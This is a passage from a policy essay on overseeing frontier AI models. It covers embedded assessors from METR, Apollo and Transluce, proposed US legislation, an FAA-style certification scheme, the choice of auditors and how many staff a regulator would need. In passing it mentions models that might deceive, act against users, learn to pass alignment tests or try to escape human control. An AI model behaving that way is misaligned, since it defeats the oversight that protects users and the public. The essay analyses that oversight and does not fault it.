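#### Whether METR is independent enough

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The essay appeared a month before the team's arrival was announced. It also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

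The objection about authority is hard to answer. An FAA designee's finding counts as the agency's own, but a METR report has no legal effect, and Anthropic can decline any request for information. The objection about independence is less conclusive. METR said publicly that Anthropic might have crossed its own threshold, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. METR also has its own money, and announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Social ties are hard to avoid while so few people have the necessary skills, as the FAA also finds when it recruits from manufacturers.

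### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. The agreements are narrower than METR's arrangement at Anthropic, and they differ from one another.

| Assessor and company | Main access | Limits on publication |
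|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Anthropic can redact within preset categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and researchers | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information and must attest to what employees say |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
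| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected internal evaluations and past test transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions, and nothing on internal-only models may appear |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

METR's task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour that the company's tests may have missed in one very large run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful actions. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, and its findings are mainly for them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of partners but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise.

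Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review, starting in early December, of how well OpenAI's evaluations detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce, a nonprofit, accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs, devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can also take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report.

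Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may publish results only for released models. Apollo argues that some of the worst risks arise during internal use. If so, the public will learn least about models whose risks may be among the most serious. The board's committee will know more and can press OpenAI to act, but it is part of the organisation under review.

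#### Talking to employees

Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They may discuss their work freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. They can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

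Before the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing similarly limited its unit members' contact with the FAA. American law now prohibits such limits. OpenAI has a reason to demand formal confirmation, since an informal remark may be wrong. But an employee who knows about a serious problem may not want managers to find out that they discussed it.

Critics interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected to this restriction and others. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and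 that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

By 4 December, Apollo itself was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps so much that Apollo could not determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Apollo's right to explain the limits of its assessment in public is already proving useful, because it lets readers tell whether an assessor found no problem or could not look for one.

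OpenAI can also affect the timing of reports. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's principles for assessors include time for it to fix problems before publication. Security researchers commonly allow this, because attackers can exploit a flaw that is published before it is fixed. The delay is harder to justify when the finding concerns a decision the company is about to make, such as whether to release a model.

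#### Judgement without a standard

Companies have some reason to be cautious about giving outside evaluators employee-like access, since it gives attackers another route to a developer's secrets. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public models in 2026 and later probed its infrastructure, though it believed they had not reached anything sensitive.

Even with better access, evaluators would still have to work out what to measure. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "auditing", because there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests. Unlike an FAA engineer, who compares evidence with a written requirement, an embedded evaluator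 often has to decide what the requirement should be, so two competent teams could reach different answers from the same records.

Redactions do more harm here than in an established field, because researchers have not agreed on the tests and need to see the evidence to improve them. If everyone agreed on the test, a reader could learn a good deal from a simple pass or fail. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has said, according to EconoTimes, that inconsistent methods make results difficult to compare and that repeating a test may require access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). The software around a model can also change its abilities, so evaluators who test the model alone may underestimate what it can do.

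### Competing plans for legislation

In 2026, the embedded evaluators need the companies' consent for everything they do. Several U.S. proposals would change that, but they differ on who may evaluate a model and when the government may stop one.

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web, a technology news site. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

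The court test would reverse the burden of proof used in aviation, where the applicant must show that its design is safe. Officials would have to prove quickly that a model was dangerous. Much of the evidence would belong to the developer, and METR could not establish an upper limit on a new model's abilities even with the developer's help. But a court would protect companies from arbitrary orders, such as a sudden, unexplained export control.

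While the field is small, leaving evaluators unlicensed would let new groups enter and spare the government from choosing among them before anyone knows which methods work. But a developer could choose a lenient or inexperienced evaluator. The FAA deals with this problem by approving each designee, which requires staff who can judge the designee's competence. If Cotra is right that the methods are unsettled, an agency would also struggle to write a licensing exam for evaluators.

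In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* went further. It proposes that the law require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training as well as releases. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would give evaluators time to examine the model before the company relied on it internally, which the government's current 30-day window does not do. Amodei opposes a general halt to development.

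David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. The plan would directly burden Anthropic and its largest rivals, which weakens the charge, but a company that helps write rules can still shape them around methods it already uses.

Congress had trouble agreeing on AI legislation even before these proposals. Transformer reported that Representative Jay Obernolte was preparing a bill in the House in April and that Representative Sam Liccardo declined to co-sponsor it.

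Anthropic has promised a further proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. If a government chose and paid the evaluators, a company could no longer replace a team whose reports it disliked. The law would still have to specify who decides which evidence the public may see.

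## An aircraft-style approval process for AI models

Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's plan would both let the US government stop a dangerous model. An aircraft-style process would go further by barring developers from releasing a model until the regulator agreed that it was safe enough. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) set out such a process in August 2024, based mainly on the FAA's type certification and run by a new federal agency. Salvador wrote it as a Harvard undergraduate, with funding from the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory.

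### Permission to train

Before training a model, a developer reports how much computing it plans to use, and any project above 10<sup>26</sup> operations needs approval. Salvador took this threshold from the US executive order on AI then in force, and no known model had yet crossed it. The agency could also require approval for a smaller model with a very unusual design. It would have to keep adjusting the threshold, because computing gets cheaper and better methods let developers train equally capable models with less computing.

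For each large project, the agency sets up a board of independent machine-learning experts and its own senior officials and inspectors, much as the FAA does for a new aircraft. The board decides how closely to follow the project based on the developer's experience, the novelty of the design, and how soon the developer wants to release the model. The release date is an odd factor to include, because a board that checked less when the deadline was tight would reward developers for hurrying.

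The developer then applies for permission to train, describing the model's design, training data, intended use, safeguards and data centre security. It must also predict a range for the model's performance at each of several checkpoints during training. The board's experts judge whether the reasoning behind the predictions is sound and verify that the safeguards and security measures exist.

Aviation has no close equivalent to these predictions. Engineers know in some detail what an aircraft should do before they build a prototype, but a developer finds out much of what a model can do only by training it. The developer has a reason to predict honestly, because overestimating the model's capabilities means paying for safeguards it doesn't need, and underestimating them may lead the agency to interrupt training.

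Suppose a developer predicts that, halfway through training, its model will solve 40 to 50 per cent of a set of hard tasks, but the model solves 65 per cent. The developer must revise its later predictions, and the agency can demand stronger security. In an extreme case, such as a model that matches the best existing ones after a third of its training, the board can order a pause.

### Agreeing the requirements during training

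While inspectors check that the training run matches what the agency authorised, other agency experts write the certification basis, the list of requirements the model must meet. The developer drafts a plan with experiments for each requirement. The FAA and its applicants settle these documents before the main tests begin. Salvador would have the agency and the developer write them during training, which usually takes several months, so that the paperwork adds less delay.

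Each requirement should be specific and testable, and together they should cover every serious way the model could cause harm. The agency can add special conditions for new abilities. For example, if checkpoint tests show that a model will be able to browse the internet by itself, the agency might require it to obey the instructions that websites publish for automated visitors.

Salvador's scheme offers some protection against the mistake the FAA made with the Boeing 787's batteries, when it approved the test plan before finishing the special conditions. The requirements, the plan and the final model must all be ready before the compliance stage starts. But the scheme weakens another protection used in aviation, where the two sides normally agree what will count as evidence before anyone has seen the results. Under Salvador's scheme, the people writing the requirements would already know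 how the model had performed at each checkpoint, and might write requirements that it could pass. The agency could reduce this risk by fixing the most important thresholds before it allows training to begin.

### Approval and afterwards

After training, the developer runs the agreed experiments, using techniques meant to draw out the model's worst behaviour, and explains how the results satisfy each requirement. The agency's experts watch some of the experiments, repeat a sample without telling the developer which ones, and run their own private tests. They have full access to the model for this work, including its internal workings.

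The board decides whether the model meets each requirement, then considers the model as a whole. If the evidence falls short, the developer can supply more, change the model and repeat much of the testing, or ask for approval for a narrower use. The final approval lists the permitted uses, and every other use is illegal, even inside the company. In principle, the rule on internal use closes the gap that Apollo Research identified in tests done just before release, though Salvador thought secret internal use would be among the hardest violations to detect and wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers.

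After release, the agency and the developer test the model again as new techniques appear. The developer reports incidents and near misses, and inspectors visit its sites. The agency can fine the company or suspend or revoke the approval. The developer must tell the agency when it plans to retrain a released model to fix a fault, but it can usually keep the model available while the agency checks the change. This rule is looser than the one in aviation, where a manufacturer needs approval before it puts a major design change into service. A developer may need to close a security hole within hours, and waiting for approval could leave users exposed.

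### Who should perform each task

Salvador gives most of the review to one agency. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a public agency should do all of this work. It compares who develops the tests, who collects the evidence and who judges it in nine auditing systems, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts, radio equipment and the cybersecurity of nuclear power plants. From this comparison, it derives a three-step method for choosing an AI auditor.

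The first step in choosing an auditor is to decide how critical the audit is. An audit is more critical if a failure could badly harm outsiders, if experts do not understand the risk well, if the company's claims are costly to verify, or if the auditor must see sensitive information. The second step is to ask who has, or could acquire, the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently. This question matters most when there are many audits and each is less critical. The last step is to pick the most suitable type of auditor: a public body, a private auditor appointed by the government, a private auditor chosen by the company, or the company's own staff.

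| Type of audit | What the auditor needs to see | Who should mainly do it |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as how a company manages risk | Internal documents and procedures | Private auditors under public supervision |
| Security | Sites and computer systems | Private auditors under public supervision, except for the most sensitive work |
| Standard benchmarks | The model's answers to set questions | Private auditors under public supervision |
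| Tests of critical risks that need deep access | The model's internal workings, or versions with extra tools | A public body, with experts it appoints |

Tests with deep access to a model score high on nearly every measure of criticality. They can reveal how to misuse the model, so a leaked report could be dangerous. The methods are not standardised, and another team cannot easily check the results. An auditor chosen by the developer might also be lenient in the hope of more work. Stein and colleagues thought a public body could manage these tests because so few companies can afford to train frontier models, although the body might still need hundreds of staff.

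Private firms could compete to run governance audits and benchmarks cheaply and to improve the methods. Accountants and other auditors have examined companies' risk procedures for decades. Benchmarks are largely automatic, and an auditor can run them without seeing how the model works. The public body would accredit the firms, set standards for their work and penalise bad audits.

This division is sensible, but the nine cases support it less firmly than the method suggests. Stein and colleagues rated seven conditions in each industry, such as potential harm and market concentration, as low, medium or high, and averaged the scores on a scale from 1 to 3. Nuclear cybersecurity scored about 2.7, aviation 2.4 and accounting 1.4. AI could score anywhere from 1.7, fairly close to accounting, to 2.9, above nuclear cybersecurity, depending on assumptions about its risks and its market. A government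 must therefore form its own view of the risk before it can apply the method.

The study also describes how industries divide the work but does not measure whether the results are good. Stein and colleagues ranked aviation second of the nine for public involvement, because the FAA plays a large part in developing tests, collecting evidence and judging it. But Boeing employees make many of those judgements in the FAA's name. An agency can be legally responsible for every finding while the company does most of the detailed work.

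### The case for private auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a larger role for private auditors. Independent firms and nonprofits would receive deep access to developers' models, records and staff. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise or move fast enough. The paper's contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could expect to do some of this auditing.

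Brundage and colleagues note that aircraft, cars and food often face more rigorous independent scrutiny than AI. In many industries, they add, that scrutiny began only after a disaster. Congress likewise tightened the law on delegation in aviation only after the two 737 MAX crashes. Brundage and colleagues argue that AI oversight needs more foresight, because AI's worst failures could be catastrophic.

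Two of their recommendations would also have been useful at Boeing. One is that auditors examine a whole company, because tests of one component can miss risks that arise from how the parts and the people interact. The engineers who treated the MAX's flight-control software as a small addition made this kind of mistake. The other is that an audit's conclusions lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true. Under such a rule, the original assessment of that software would have expired when Boeing gave it more power.

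Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance that indicate how far an audit can be trusted. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they can rule out significant deception. The top two levels are not yet technically possible, so a private auditor today cannot be sure that a developer has not hidden something important. A public agency would have the same technical problem, but it could inspect sites without an invitation and punish a company for lying.

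The disagreement over deep access is smaller if the government appoints and pays the private auditor. Stein and colleagues accept such auditors for critical work, and organisations like METR already have people who can do it. The agency could use such auditors while it trains its own staff, as long as it keeps enough expertise to recognise a poor report.

### One review from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to offer a new model to the public, and the agency must decide whether the model would give people dangerous help with biology. The three-step method might divide the work as follows.

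| Task | Agency | Outside assessor | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the threshold | Decides | Advises on what is measurable | Comments |
| Plan the tests | Approves the plan | Designs a trial with volunteers | Describes the model and its safeguards |
| Confirm the model's identity | Checks the files and settings | Records the version it tests | Certifies that this is the version it will release |
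| Run standard benchmarks | Audits the assessor's work | Runs them independently | Runs them first |
| Run tests with deep access | Leads them | Lends specialists with security clearance | Provides the model and technical help |
| Run the trial | Observes and reanalyses the data | Runs it | Provides access |
| Decide whether the model complies | Makes the finding | Reports its results | Argues that the evidence is sufficient |

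The agency sets the threshold itself because the threshold determines how much risk the public should bear. Biologists can estimate what a given amount of help would let someone do, but they cannot determine from biology alone how much is acceptable. Suppose the agency decides that access to the model may raise the share of novices who complete a set of laboratory tasks by at most ten percentage points. The tasks use safe materials but require some of the same skills as dangerous work.

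The benchmarks come first because they are cheap. If the model does no better on biology questions than older models that have caused no concern, the agency may need only a small trial. A high score justifies the more expensive tests, but it does not prove that the model is dangerous, since someone can answer questions about laboratory work and still be bad at doing it.

For the tests with deep access, the agency's experts use a version of the model without its usual refusals. If even this version gives little useful help, the safeguards matter less. If it gives a lot, the case for release depends on the safeguards, and the experts must try hard to break them. The agency would then need to examine the developer's security closely too, because anyone who stole the model could remove its refusals.

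The assessor recruits 400 novices for the trial and gives half of them the model, with its safeguards on. The other half have only the ordinary internet. In the second group 24 per cent complete the tasks, against 30 per cent of those with the model. The rise of six points is below the threshold, but the trial is small. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the rise is

**0.06 ± 1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 200 + 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.06 ± 0.087**

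The true effect could therefore plausibly be anything from a fall of about three points to a rise of about 15. The developer could truthfully announce that the trial had found no statistically significant effect, but the agency could point out that the trial had not ruled out a rise above ten points.

Whether the model passes depends on how the requirement is worded. It passes if the agency must prove that the model helps, but fails for now if the developer must show that the rise is below ten points, as an aircraft applicant must show compliance. The first rule would also give developers a reason to favour small trials, which rarely prove anything. With the same success rates, the assessor would need about 940 people in each group to bring the top of the interval down to ten points. The agency should calculate the necessary trial size when it approves the plan, because a developer that has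 already paid for a trial of 400 people will object to paying for one nearly five times as large.

The developer could pay for the larger trial, or strengthen the safeguards and repeat the affected tests. It could also ask for approval to offer the model only to vetted laboratories, which would need a different requirement. In each case, the agency makes the final finding and must weigh all the evidence together. If the agency's experts had broken the safeguards in an afternoon, even a large trial with reassuring results would be weak evidence of safety, because the volunteers may not have tried to bypass them.

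### Whether company staff could act for the agency

In this example, the developer's employees make no findings. An AI agency short of experts would be tempted to let them, as the FAA did. Salvador suggests that an agency could ask developers it trusts more to supply automated tests, so that only its senior decision-makers would need rare technical skills. But senior officials who have never run the tests may struggle to tell when a developer's tests are too easy, much as FAA engineers could not judge the Boeing 747-400's flight management system.

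Company staff do have advantages. They know how the model was trained, can start work at once, and may recognise an odd result that an outsider would dismiss as noise. Developers also update their models so often that an agency could not repeat every test after every change.

Developers sometimes act when tests find problems with their models. Brundage and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute and the American CAISI found safety problems in pre-release tests, which the developers then addressed. But those testers worked for public bodies, and a company can more easily pressure its own staff. Salvador cites a 2024 *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had pressed its safety team to speed up tests to meet a launch date.

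Such pressure matters most when the results are ambiguous, as in the trial of 400 novices. A company may readily fix a clear fault but urge its staff to interpret a borderline result in the model's favor. Outsiders are also less likely to hear about a borderline result, because it doesn't delay the model's release.

On the other hand, employees can expose what their managers hide. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions in laboratory tests but not in normal driving, and gave regulators false explanations for the difference. In 2015, Salvador recounts, an employee defied supervisors and told regulators about the devices.

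None of these employees was acting for a regulator, so the cases are only indirect evidence about delegated authority. An FAA unit member applies a public rule, is legally protected from interference, and can report problems directly to the agency. Employees of AI companies would need the same rules, protection, and access before their findings could count as a government's. They would also need to be separate from the people who write the company's safety reports. Otherwise, the same employees would make the case that the company complies and then decide whether it does.

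Even with those protections, the agency should delegate only tests with a settled method and a clear result. After a minor update, a designated employee could rerun a fixed set of benchmarks and confirm that the scores are still within agreed limits. The agency could repeat some of the runs without warning and withdraw the employee's authority if the results did not match. The agency itself should handle the biology threshold, carry out the attacks on the safeguards, and make the final finding.

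Under American law, the FAA may not delegate findings on an airliner's most dangerous features until it has validated the underlying assumptions about how people will behave. An AI agency could follow a similar rule and not delegate a test of a dangerous ability until its own experts had confirmed that the test brings out the model's best performance. Otherwise, a designated employee could follow the approved procedure exactly, report the result honestly, and still pass a dangerous model.

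## How many experts an AI regulator would need

An agency that ran the hardest tests on a model and made the final finding itself would need its own specialists in biology, cyberattacks, machine learning and several other fields. Published staffing estimates run from 160 people to about 900, but they are for different bodies. Nobody has yet run such an agency and recorded how long the work takes.

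The lower figures come from Europe. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 people in the AI Office's safety and compliance units alone (Transformer, *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*). The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). For comparison, the European Commission promised 200 for the team that enforces its law on online platforms (European Business Review). The AI Office's safety unit has a little over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

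### Scaling up from aviation

Stein and colleagues derived the estimate of 600 to 900 from their count of about 1,800 federal staff who audit American aviation, 70 to 90 per cent of them technical. They scaled that number to a US AI industry that they put at $25 billion a year in 2024. They recommended that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the US or EU plan for hundreds of staff.

Most of the people they counted don't review aircraft designs. Of the 1,822, only 452 belong to the Aircraft Certification Service. The other 1,370 work for Flight Standards. Both numbers are themselves estimates. Stein and colleagues divided each service's staff equally among its main responsibilities, then counted the responsibilities that resembled auditing. They set the total against $63 billion of US revenue from commercial aircraft:

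**1,822 ÷ 63 × 25 ≈ 723**

Flight Standards oversees airlines, pilots and mechanics, which an AI regulator would not have to do. The same calculation using only the certification staff gives about 179.

The choice of industry matters even more. About 1,200 federal staff review medical devices, but that industry is so large that the method gives an estimate of only 100 to 200 staff for an AI regulator. The estimate rises to 1,250 to 2,000 when the comparison is cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, a tiny market with about 40 federal staff. Stein and colleagues called their figures "only a first, simplistic estimate" and acknowledged that the size of the AI industry may not match the demand for audits.

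### Why revenue is a poor measure

The aviation figures imply 24 to 36 staff for every $1 billion of revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune, citing the Wall Street Journal. At that ratio, OpenAI alone would need 1,200 to 1,800 federal auditors. The upper figure is about as many as Stein and colleagues counted for all of American aviation.

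Even the revenue figure depends on how sales through partners are counted. Axios reported in October that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI had included those sales in full. The extra $20 billion would have added 480 to 720 auditors to the estimate, although there would have been no more models to examine.

AI developers' revenue rises mainly because more people pay to use a model. In aviation, growth brings the government more work because every new airliner needs its own airworthiness certificate and years of maintenance. But an AI developer can serve ten times as many customers with copies of one model, which the agency needs to test only once. Wider use brings more incidents to investigate, but they don't increase in proportion to use.

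Revenue also leaves out some of the riskiest work. A model that a company uses only internally earns nothing directly, and neither does the first model from a new developer. Ten companies with $5 billion each in revenue would probably submit more models than one company with $50 billion. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) makes the related point that regulators would need more capacity if the industry became less concentrated.

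Revenue is a better guide to what the industry can afford. The FAA's Aircraft Certification Service costs about $250,000 per employee a year. At that rate, an agency of 200 people would cost $50 million a year, or 0.1 per cent of OpenAI's revenue. Stein and colleagues suggest funding through a mix of public money and industry fees.

### Starting from the reviews

An agency can instead estimate the hours of work, as the FAA does. An AI regulator has no past hours to average, so it must begin with assumptions:

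**reviewers = (reviews per year × risk areas × people per area × weeks per test) ÷ weeks each reviewer spends on reviews**

The assumptions in the main case below are illustrative, though published work gives a rough guide to most of them.

- **Reviews per year: 20.** *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites a count from early 2025 of six new models in two months, each trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is a rate of 36 a year, but one regulator might not need to review all of them.
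- **Risk areas per review: 5.** The British institute's job page, the AI Security Institute's *Current openings*, lists teams for cyberattacks and autonomous systems, chemistry and biology, human influence, alignment, and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). These teams don't correspond exactly to five risks, but five is a reasonable number.
- **People per area: 8.** Stein and colleagues allow up to a dozen to collect evidence on a single threat.
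- **Weeks per test: 4.** Stein and colleagues asked 11 experts from AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits how much work an audit takes. The answers for in-depth tests assumed a month each.
- **Weeks each reviewer spends on reviews: 20 a year.** The rest goes on leave, training, building new tests and following models already released. This figure is a guess.

The main case therefore needs

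**(20 × 5 × 8 × 4) ÷ 20 = 160 reviewers**

This equals Pour Demain's figure, but the match means little because other plausible assumptions give very different totals. The next table shows the totals from changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Main case | Lower value | Reviewers | Higher value | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews per year | 20 | 10 | 80 | 60 | 480 |
| Risk areas per review | 5 | 3 | 96 | 8 | 256 |
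| People per area | 8 | 4 | 80 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Weeks per test | 4 | 2 | 80 | 8 | 320 |
| Weeks on reviews per reviewer | 20 | 15 | 213 | 30 | 107 |

Doubling any of the first four assumptions doubles the answer, so the least certain one, the number of people per area, matters most. The figure of 100 comes from the same 11 experts. In the first half of 2024, they estimated that within one to three years, an in-depth test of a serious risk could need 10 to 100 people for a month. For some of the same tests, they estimated that five or fewer people were needed at the time. Nobody can narrow this range much until agencies publish how many hours real tests take.

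The number of experts needed also depends on the number of reviews, which the agency partly controls by deciding what counts as a new model. If every substantial update needs a full review, 20 reviews a year could easily become 60.

These totals leave out lawyers, managers and support staff. If reviewers made up 80 per cent of the agency's staff, roughly the technical share in aviation, an agency with 160 reviewers would employ 200 people. According to Transformer, the British institute had about 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. At that ratio, the agency would need about 440 people.

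#### How much delegation saves

The agency could pass some of the work to outsiders. Suppose that supervising delegated work takes a fifth of the time that doing it would. With the other assumptions unchanged, the agency would need these numbers of reviewers:

| Reviews per year | Nothing delegated | Half delegated | 80 per cent delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 48 | 29 |
| 20 | 160 | 96 | 58 |
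| 40 | 320 | 192 | 115 |
| 60 | 480 | 288 | 173 |

If reviews rose from 20 to 60, an agency that delegated 80 per cent of the work would still need slightly more people than it would to do 20 reviews without delegating.

It would also be hard to delegate 80 per cent of the hours safely, because most of the time goes on tests with deep access, which the agency should lead. According to the experts' figures, the benchmarks for one model take three to eight person-weeks in total, while a single in-depth test takes 40 to 400. Delegating every benchmark would therefore save the agency very little time.

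It could save more by appointing outside experts for the in-depth tests and paying them itself. But Christoph describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even thinner than the AI Office's small supervisory unit. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes enlarging the pool through a body that would accredit and fund evaluators, so that they no longer depend on companies to choose them.

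Outside organisations can also build tests. In October 2026 the data company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge chemistry risks. Scale developed it in partnership with the US testing centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The AI Security Institute has released its evaluation toolkit, Inspect, and in June 2026 added more of the software behind its tests. If shared tools gave each reviewer 25 weeks a year for reviews instead of 20, the number of reviewers needed in the main case would fall from 160 to 128.

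#### Busy months and small countries

An annual average doesn't account for reviews that overlap. Each review in the main case occupies 40 people for four weeks. If four developers submitted models in the same month, all 160 reviewers would be busy, with nobody on leave or building new tests. EASA can postpone an application when it is short of staff, but an agency with a fixed 30-day window would have to test less. Stein and colleagues recommend keeping some spare capacity and a list of accredited experts with contracts already agreed.

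Even an agency that reviewed only one model a year would need 40 people, in five teams of eight, for the month of the review, although the formula gives only eight full-time reviewers. A small country could borrow most of the 40 or share them with its neighbours.

### Recruiting the reviewers

In the US, money is the immediate obstacle. The US testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, until recently CAISI), still has a budget of only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). At the FAA's cost per employee, that would support 40 people. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law and authorise funding for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*,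 2026).

A larger budget would not close the pay gap. Transformer found that the EU AI Office advertised lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn more than $1 million a year in total compensation. Senior public posts in Britain pay somewhat better. In October 2026, The Alan Turing Institute offered £96,000 to £115,000 for the post of *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*. The British government offered up to £163,000 for a director to promote the use of AI across departments, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* (2026).

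The pay gap is narrower outside the leading companies. In salary data that Stein and colleagues collected in 2024, the average American deep-learning engineer earned $150,000 to $182,000, depending on the source. The FAA offered up to about $174,000 for one engineering post in 2026. A regulator that paid like the FAA could therefore compete for many good engineers, but not for most who have trained a frontier model. It needs at least a few people who have, because someone without that experience may not know which records to ask for.

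#### Hiring rules

Britain has shown that recruiting experts takes more than high pay. Its government designed the AI Security Institute to work like a start-up, let it pay more than usual civil-service rates and opened many of its technical jobs to nearly all nationalities. The institute hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. The EU AI Office can hire only EU citizens, is under pressure to balance nationalities and takes months to hire someone, so some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. At least two of its staff left for the British institute in 2025.

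US agencies can use direct hiring, which skips the usual ranking of candidates, as the FAA does for some engineers. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act also allows them to borrow staff from universities and some nonprofits, but not from companies. These secondments last two years, with a possible extension to four. They suit a field that changes quickly, because a borrowed researcher brings recent experience. The agency loses that experience when the researcher leaves, so it still needs permanent staff who can judge the work.

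Good candidates also want to know that their work will count. CAISSI's director was hired and fired within days in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Closer ties to the president may put off scientists who want to publish their results or fear political pressure, though some people argue that such ties could bring the centre more influence and money.

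#### Conflicts of interest

The best-qualified candidates often come from the companies they would review. US criminal law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own financial interests. A researcher who still owns shares in a developer would have to obtain a waiver, stay out of many reviews, or sell the shares, which can be hard if the company is private.

Reviewers also need a period in which they don't examine their former employer's models. If three of the eight cyberattack specialists had come from the same developer in the past year, only five could review that developer's next model. The rule would exclude the most reviewers when the developer is a company that trains many of the experts, and those companies are likely to have the most capable models.

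Rules for people who leave are harder to set. Stein and colleagues warn that public auditors can lose independence if they hope to work for a company they regulate. Federal law permanently bars former officials from representing a company to the government on a specific matter they handled, but it does not generally stop them from working there. A one-year ban on joining any AI developer would be much stricter, but it would discourage applicants, since few other employers need their skills. The agency could pay salaries during the ban, but for someone who had served three years, this would add a third to what it spent on their salary. A narrower ban on helping the new employer with its submissions to the agency would deter fewer people and still prevent the most obvious abuse.

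#### Security and computing

Stein and colleagues recommend security clearance for anyone with deep access to a highly capable model, and *Certified Safe* also calls for strong information and personnel security at the regulator. A leak could help attackers or reveal one company's methods to another. Clearance rules out some candidates, especially foreigners, and takes time. If reviewers stayed for three years but spent the first six months waiting for clearance, they would be available for sensitive work only five-sixths of the time, and the agency would need 192 people to do the work of 160.

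Reviewers need enough computing power to run long tests, and secure facilities for testing models without their usual safeguards. A regulator needs its own computing budget, because if it relied on developers to pay for computing, as Transluce does at OpenAI, they could limit its tests by providing too little.

### Using AI to review AI

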